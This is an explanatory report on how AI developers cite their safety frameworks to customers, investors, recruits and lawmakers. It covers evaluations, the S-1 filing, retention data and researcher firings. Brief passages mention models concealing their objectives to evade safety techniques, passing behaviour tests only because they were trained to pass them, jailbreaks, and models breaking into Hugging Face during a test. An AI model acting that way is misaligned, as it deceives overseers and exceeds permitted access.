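# How AI developers use their safety frameworks in marketing, recruiting and lobbying, compared with earlier industries' safety programs

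## What are AI safety frameworks, and how can one serve as a brand?

An AI safety framework, or scaling policy, is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will test those models for catastrophic risks and what precautions it will take if a test finds something dangerous. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law at the time required the companies to publish these documents.

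Executives at these companies also cite the documents to customers, investors, job candidates and legislators, who have no part in carrying them out. A framework can therefore work as a kind of brand, much as the safety programs of older industries did.

### What a framework contains

Companies use different terms in their frameworks, but the frameworks share several elements, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compares in a document it updated in December 2025. The developer picks a capability that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that reaches it.

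When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in October 2024, it named the two halves of this scheme. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which existing protections are no longer enough. The *required safeguards* are the stronger protections a model must have once it reaches that level. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI settled on two capability levels in the April 2025 version of its framework. A model with "High" capability could widen existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development.

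The first RSP, for example, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic 2023). It put Anthropic's own Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, among other things, access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already made possible. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff were to test for signs of level 3 every time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic could continue training a model at or near level 3 only if its security was strong enough that criminal hackers or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model. It could release the model only after expert testers had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous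 topic trying and failing to get useful help from it. Anthropic committed to pause training if the security was not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause.

Developers' own employees decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and at Anthropic and OpenAI the executives responsible for revenue also make the final decision on whether it is safe enough to sell. Under the October 2024 version of the RSP, Anthropic's staff write up the test results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final determination. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, before releasing a model. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* created a Safety Advisory Group of the company's senior staff. Under the later version, that group recommends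 safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The company also assesses its own compliance. In a review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The delay was short, and a company intent on concealment would not have reported it, but Anthropic itself set the deadline, judged the risk of missing it and then extended the deadline.

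Self-assessment can also go against a company's commercial interest. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had also just had a security incident involving another of its models. It paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI had written the threshold and run the tests itself, and its conclusion required it to put stronger safeguards in place.

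The company also controls amendments. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the RSP, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework". The policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026.

Governments have encouraged this arrangement. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

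The UK and Republic of Korea governments published the pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under it, each company was to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and describe how it would stay below it. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that point. The companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough, and they may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The pledge sets no penalty for falling short. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the press release and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

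### Rule, promise and selling point

In the same press release, some signatories presented their own plans for managing risk as credentials. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the pledge a step toward wider use of safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic, described the company as a "safety-focused organization" and pointed to its rigorous policies and its testing.

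*Safety branding* is the use of a safety program to win customers, staff, investors or political goodwill, whether or not the program works. The term is not an accusation. A hospital that advertises its low infection rate is engaged in safety branding even if its infection control works well.

A safety framework can be an internal rule, a public promise and a selling point at once. It governs what employees may do, and it gives outsiders grounds for complaint if the company does something else. Anthropic presented the first RSP as both rule and promise on its opening page, calling it a "public commitment" and noting that it mostly concerned internal testing and development. A framework also gives buyers and recruits a reason to prefer the company to its competitors. For example, an engineer can read the RSP's clause about pausing as an instruction to stop a training run, a member of the public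 can read it as an assurance that Anthropic will forgo income if it has to, and someone with two job offers may read it as a reason to choose Anthropic.

A framework can serve one of these uses without the other. A company that held its staff to a strict rule but never published it would have a working program and no brand. Another could build a brand with just a press release about a policy too loosely worded to constrain anyone. Even a sincere company faces a conflict, because it should revise its rules as the evidence changes, but each revision makes its public promise less credible.

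Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been unusually open about the appeal of its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then become "much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure. He calls this process a "Race to the Top", and on this view a good reputation helps improve safety by pushing competitors to copy the practice. In the same essay, he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that it believes in principles he wants Congress to write into law. Amodei's company benefits from the process he describes, and he identifies the practice only as "X". A rival may also become interested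 in a practice without adopting it.

### Why a working program is hard to recognise

Two developers could publish identical safety frameworks even if one has rebuilt its security, hired testers and stopped a training run, while the other has only published the document. A customer could not tell the companies apart by reading their frameworks. Their safety records would not help much either, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one would be expected from either company.

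The developer with only the PDF is an example of *symbolic adoption*, which means joining or announcing a program without making the changes it calls for. A company can do this without lying, because it may announce a program in good faith and then never find the money or time for it.

Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding the evidence. Some of the information would help malicious actors, as Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and some of it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The Seoul pledge contains a similar exception. But a company whose safety program did little could give the same reasons.

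Openness would not settle everything either. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it was trained to pass such tests. If she is right, a developer can carry out every step in its framework and still not know whether the framework works.

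The usual remedy is *third-party verification*, a check by an outside body that a company does what its program calls for. Developers accept the need for it in principle. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in the company's public benefit report that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith" (Anthropic, 2026). The difficulty is in the terms outsiders work under. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that AI could automate AI research, then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual guardrails and let the evaluators read the model's raw reasoning. METR also disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication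 because of the sensitive information involved.

In the autumn of 2026 the companies began to offer outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and that their tasks would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic conceded that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them. A METR team received similar access in October. The field is small, and METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the first RSP.

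That November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had brought in four outside groups, including METR. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the program fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses a further problem, that even an evaluator embedded in the company may produce nothing the public can use.

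### Who is watching, and what they can see

A framework has three main audiences outside the offices where executives apply it, and they do not all have the same view.

Buyers and investors see the published policy, the test results a company chooses to release with a model, and the product itself. The product is a poor guide to the company's safety practices. For example, a customer can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot refuses an offensive request, but learns almost nothing from this about whether a thief could steal the model.

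Staff see far more than customers do. Some of them run the tests and know whether the safeguards existed on the day the company said they did. Anthropic's employees can report breaches of the RSP through a dedicated channel, and since early 2026 they have also had a way to ask informal questions about possible violations. But job candidates, whom the brand is supposed to attract, know little more than customers until after they join. Even employees have a partial view, since the first RSP called for restricting knowledge of training techniques to those who need it.

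Lawmakers see the published documents and hear what companies tell them. Under the Seoul pledge, developers should also give their home governments, "as appropriate", details that they cannot make public. At an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The delay was not a refusal, but it shows how little a government can see when it depends on companies' cooperation. Legislators could compel disclosure, but a company may be citing its framework to persuade them that they don't need to.

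A recurring question in the comparison with other industries is whether using a safety program as a brand helps or harms its function as a rule for the company's conduct. It could help, because a company that has advertised a commitment has more to lose by breaking it, and employees who joined because of it will notice if it lapses. It could do harm if the audience cannot tell a working program from a symbolic one, because the company then gets its reward when it announces the program, and whatever it later spends on keeping its word brings no visible return. AI frameworks have existed only since 2023, which leaves little time to find out, while the chemical industry has been promoting its own safety program, Responsible Care, since 1985.

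## What do developers tell customers and investors about their frameworks?

In an undated information sheet for businesses, from the period of its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic listed the RSP among its main contributions to AI safety. It told buyers that the policy and Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles, provide "explicit ethical guidelines that can drive your responsible AI strategy". It also said that its safety measures in general lead to fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of regulatory fines.

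Anthropic also used the policy's rating system as a selling point in the sheet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just learned to operate a computer by reading the screen and moving the cursor, and Anthropic assured buyers that the model was still at AI Safety Level 2. This meant that Anthropic had not found abilities that called for stronger protections than it already had. A higher level means a more dangerous model, and a program that only plays chess would be at level 1, but a buyer could easily mistake the rating for a quality grade.

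Dario Amodei has cited the policy in the same way. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president asked how he would answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was "all marketing". Amodei pointed to a delay of about six months in releasing the first Claude, years of research with no commercial value, and the RSP, which he said other companies had followed within months. He also expected Anthropic to be able to make level 3 models safe to release "without compromising their commercial viability".

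More often, though, the company's executives talk to customers about safety in a broader sense. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a profile in Fortune magazine. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, explained customers' preference for Claude by asking, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* summarises a WIRED interview in which Daniela Amodei made the commercial case by saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". All three were talking about a product that behaves well for paying customers, not a policy on catastrophic risk.

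OpenAI's pitch to companies is mostly about protecting their data. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists encryption, keys that customers control, and settings for how long OpenAI keeps their information, including an option to keep none. These features protect a customer's files, whereas the Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm to the public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report the results of framework tests in the technical documents that accompany new models (system cards or model cards), but a purchasing manager would need some expertise to use them.

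The two kinds of safety can also conflict. A developer has to monitor customers' activity to catch someone using a model for a cyberattack, but many customers pay extra to keep that activity private. In August 2026 OpenAI was promoting Private Safety Processing, a feature meant to detect dangerous patterns of use while limiting access to sensitive business information. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* connected the feature to the growing difficulty of monitoring AI systems that work for long periods. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

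### What the policy covers and what buyers want

When Anthropic launched its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in September 2023, it told customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude" or make Anthropic's products less available. The policy itself said that its commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful models. It described protecting customers' privacy and building reliable systems as separate work that the policy complemented. By Anthropic's own account, then, a company that bought access to Claude that autumn got the same product it would have got without the RSP.

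In the same announcement, Anthropic compared the policy to the testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before a product goes on sale, which "ultimately benefits customers". The analogy is only partly right, because a crash test protects the person who buys the car, while a test of whether Claude could help someone build a biological weapon protects everyone, whether or not they are customers. An insurer that summarises claims with Claude benefits from that test as a member of the public, and would benefit just as much if another company had paid for it. The insurer needs its own purchase to provide accurate summaries, confidentiality and something to show its auditors.

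Anthropic's RSP is no longer the relevant document even for compliance. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers its duties under SB 53 (California's 2025 law on advanced AI) and other rules.

The gap has narrowed since 2023 because the RSP eventually changed the product. To meet its own level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, additional AI models that screen what users type and what Claude writes back. It switched on the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. These safeguards are aimed at chemical and biological weapons, but the same kind of engineering can help against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model past its restrictions. Businesses have their own reasons to worry about jailbreaks. According to Kahn, many of Anthropic's business customers feel that Claude is harder to push into giving weapon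 instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. The RSP addresses only the weapon instructions, but a customer who has seen a model resist one kind of abuse may reasonably trust it a little more to resist the others.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted one in June 2026, but confidentially, so the filing did not make its wording public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a global slowdown in advanced AI, released new flagship models and filed to go public.

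Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October. Its opening page describes the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Directors of such a corporation must weigh the public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's reputation for safety is also part of what shareholders are buying, since the company told investors that businesses may choose it because it positions itself as focused on safety, and that a lapse, even a perceived one, could lose it customers.

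Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. It gave the example of delaying the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It added that its directors' duties to the public could reduce the value of its shares.

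The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal concerned limits on use rather than the RSP, but it shows how a principle may attract some buyers and drive off others.

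Anthropic's sales sheet gives a more favourable impression of its safeguards than its prospectus does. Anthropic tells business customers that rigorous safety measures "significantly reduce the risk" of unintended behaviour. It tells investors that the safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Both accounts can be true, since a safeguard can greatly reduce a risk and still sometimes fail, but a customer who had seen only the sales sheet would know much less about the failures.

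The law explains much of the difference. The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that for five years talking about existential risk had been an easy way for Anthropic to distinguish itself, whereas a company can be held liable for what it writes in a prospectus. Liability also biases a prospectus toward listing every conceivable danger, because it is harder for shareholders to sue over a risk they were warned about. Chakravorti (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the risk section made up about 30 percent of the filing, and that Anthropic cautioned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". He objected that the filing described AI's harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, it mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of workers' skills.

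Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic's S-1 was. Nolan thought it might contain the wildest risk disclosures ever seen from a company trying to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues almost the opposite, that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so as to sound like a normal company. They were comparing the filing with different things. It is startling next to other prospectuses, few of which warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but restrained next to Amodei's essays.

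The filing also describes how Anthropic decides whether to release a model. A team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay or restrict it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, compared this process with the RSP, which is stricter when Anthropic wants to proceed largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. Sharma called these safeguards substantive but asked whether Anthropic would still follow them after missing a revenue target. He suggested that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, since a pause clause has no practical effect if the company cannot afford to pause.

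Investors have so far shown little sign of considering the details of the policy when they value Anthropic. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* pointed out that it raised $30 billion that same month at a valuation of $380 billion. An outside evaluator had lowered Anthropic's grade for safety practices in October 2025, and that had not slowed the company's rise in value either. Revenue was growing fast enough over this period to hide a modest penalty, so we can conclude only that any penalty was small compared with the growth.

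### Whether the framework wins sales

The testimony that comes closest to linking the RSP with a purchase is in Anthropic's sales sheet. Don Permezel, a vice president at the banking software company nCino, recalled that one of his team's first questions to AI providers was "what does their trust and security policy and framing look like?" Anthropic seemed to him to be ahead of its competitors. But he did not name the RSP, he immediately went on to praise the model's performance, and Anthropic chose the quotation.

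Kahn reported something similar from Salesforce, the business software company. Its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than competing models. This is better evidence than a testimonial because the pressure came from buyers, but it only shows how secure they thought the model was, and they could have formed that view without reading the RSP.

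Other customers gave different reasons. The design company Figma picked Claude for a new product because it was impressed by the model's code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office tasks after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, concluded that contracts like these are "not safety partnerships" and that Anthropic won them in head-to-head procurement contests. He may be too dismissive, because a buyer can require a certain level of safety before it compares performance, and its explanation for choosing the winner would then leave out that requirement.

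Market share data do not show whether safety frameworks affect purchases, because they record which models companies use and not why. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, published survey data in 2025 in which Anthropic had about a third of the business market, against 25 percent for OpenAI and about 20 percent for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures.

Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment offers a rough test of whether that promise attracted customers. If many had been buying Claude because of it, some should have left afterwards. But by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. He considered this growth slow for the company, and blamed unpopular models, stronger competition and problems with how long its Fable model retains customers' data. The data retention problem suggests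 that customers care about the kind of terms a corporate lawyer reads before signing.

Advertising safety may put some people off. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argued that engineers, business buyers and investors took the RSP and Amodei's warnings as signs of diligence, while the general public mostly heard that AI was dangerous. By the 1930s airlines were already keeping mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. When Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and asked whether AI can be trusted, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire.

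Gioino cites polls showing widespread distrust of AI, but the polls don't show that Anthropic's message caused it. Amodei blames the distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough benefits. Also, unlike AI companies, airlines can stay silent about safety because passengers know that a government agency has certified the plane.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that publishing the RSP would start what Amodei calls a "race to the top." Rivals would copy a safeguard that had won a company customers or good publicity, and the first company, having lost its advantage, would have a reason to adopt another. The whole industry would become safer even if each company was only looking after its own sales and some customers never read the policy.

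There is some evidence that companies have imitated one another's safety measures. In its own assessment, published in February 2026, Anthropic credited the RSP with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies. Some companies had also introduced classifiers against biological weapons, which is more encouraging than copying documents because a classifier is a working safeguard. But it is hard to say how much of the imitation was due to competition for customers. Google DeepMind's framework appeared eight months after Anthropic's, in the same month that governments gathered companies in Seoul to promise such documents.

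The mechanism also depends on customers noticing better safeguards, and they can judge resistance to jailbreaks far more easily than security against theft or the quality of a test for dangerous abilities. Competition should therefore improve the visible safeguards first, and a company could neglect the others without losing sales. It would help somewhat if buyers followed Sharma's advice and negotiated the right to be told when promised protections materially change, to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, to leave the contract.

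Cost is the other limit. Anthropic found that it could meet its level 3 standard alone and "at reasonable costs", but warned that this might not hold for higher levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, identifies the company's main justification for rewriting the policy as a collective action problem: if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible companies could take the lead. That fear is hard to reconcile with a strong race to the top, because a developer that slowed down would gain business if customers rewarded caution enough.

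Competition on safety seems to work for safeguards that are cheap or that customers want anyway, and to falter when safety means releasing a model later than a competitor. In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, Savine quotes Amodei telling a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under incredible commercial pressure and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do". By October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company was prepared to admit outside evaluators even if other developers did not, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did the same.

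## How do frameworks figure in recruiting and keeping staff?

Anthropic was recruiting on its reputation for safety more than two years before it had a safety framework. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Nolan's sources were several former employees, some of whom said that personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Amodei gave a milder account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, saying that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

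Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Anthropic's reputation for safety was therefore already attracting staff before the company put its commitments in writing in the RSP.

Anthropic's job advertisements mostly promote its mission, which their standard text describes as creating reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems. They also appeal to scientific ambition by predicting that the AI research with the most impact will be "big science". A safety framework matters most in advertisements for the people who will run it. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on the Preparedness Framework, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned on X that the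 job would be stressful. The salary suggests that OpenAI wanted someone senior, but an applicant can't infer from it how often the company's leadership will accept the team's advice.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would issue staff other than the co-founders a special class of share, which carries votes on a few limited matters and no claim to any money. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As Nolan noted, Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that there is worry about existential risk "within our organization". Few companies would tell investors this about their staff, but it would not surprise anyone who had joined from the safety community.

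### What the hiring figures can show

The most cited figures on where AI researchers work come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. Its May 2025 talent report found that Anthropic kept its staff better than its main competitors did (SignalFire, 2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes the measure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later.

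| Company | Staff still there after two years | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | 67% | December 2023 |
| Meta | 64% | February 2025 |

Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire's follow-up that July, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), reported that 88 percent of candidates accepted Anthropic's offers for technical roles and 95 percent accepted its offers for sales and marketing roles.

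The dates make it hard to credit the RSP for these numbers. Everyone in the group that TechRepublic describes had joined Anthropic before the policy existed, so it might have helped to keep them but could not have attracted them. Fortune (2025) describes the same 80 percent as covering employees hired over the previous two years, most of whom would have joined after the RSP came out. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the policy could have attracted these employees. Retention also doesn't follow the order in which the companies published their frameworks. OpenAI had one five months before Google DeepMind did and kept far fewer of its people. Four companies are too few to prove much either way. If the framework is the attraction, it is also odd that salespeople accepted offers more readily than the engineers who would have to carry it out.

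SignalFire explained part of the flow more simply: Anthropic was "the hot new startup", while Google DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff ready to move. It still called the scale of the shift striking. Shares are another explanation, because employees of a young company usually earn their equity over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave early. That is a strong reason to stay when the company's value is climbing. Research reputation matters too, because ambitious engineers want to work on the best models with colleagues they admire. A database of career moves doesn't show whether someone joined for the RSP or for the shares. Separating these motives would take something like a survey of candidates who held competing offers, or a comparison of acceptance rates just before and after a company published or weakened its framework.

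A bidding war in the summer of 2025 came closer to testing whether frameworks help keep staff. Meta was offering enormous pay to researchers at rival laboratories, and Amodei refused to match it because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to a summary by the trade site OODA Loop, he said that his employees were staying anyway. If so, some of them turned down a lot of money. But they also kept their stake in a company that was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, so staying may also have been the better financial choice.

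More recently, researchers have moved to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, another prominent researcher, left it for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, who once led OpenAI's safety systems team, was reportedly returning to the company to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

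### What employees know

After they join, employees can compare the framework with what happens at work. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The newspaper cited anonymous sources familiar with the process. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

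Staff can also leave, and their departures attract attention when the company has advertised its concern for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then held to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company then dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply.

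OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety researchers within a few months that year, but not all of them were as critical as Leike. His co-leader, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. John Schulman, a co-founder who followed Leike to Anthropic that August, wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and was not leaving for lack of support. He left Anthropic about six months later.

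The Preparedness Framework had little bearing on Leike's complaint, because a company could follow it fully while giving its long-term safety research too little computing power. But the Post's report concerned testing that the framework called for. An applicant who takes a framework as a sign of a company's general priorities may be assuming much more than the company has promised.

### Speaking up

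Unlike Leike, many employees leaving OpenAI had reason to think they could not criticise it in public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company then released former employees from the agreements. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. That July, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

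In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. A safety framework can partly make up for this by giving employees a specific rule to cite when the company breaks it.

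Developers have since written some protections into their frameworks. Under the October 2024 version of the RSP, Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promises in the policy to protect people who report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets any employee report a suspected violation and commits the company to investigate. But neither document gives staff general permission to share confidential information, and a safety researcher may find it hard to describe a problem to an outsider without sharing some.

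OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, the company said they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three denied this a week later in an open letter to bodies that included the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI had set up under its framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

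*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

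OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether the company would have forgiven someone else for the same lapse. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing the safety work the company hired him for. The researchers also feared that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues who do not know what they may disclose have good reason to tell METR less.

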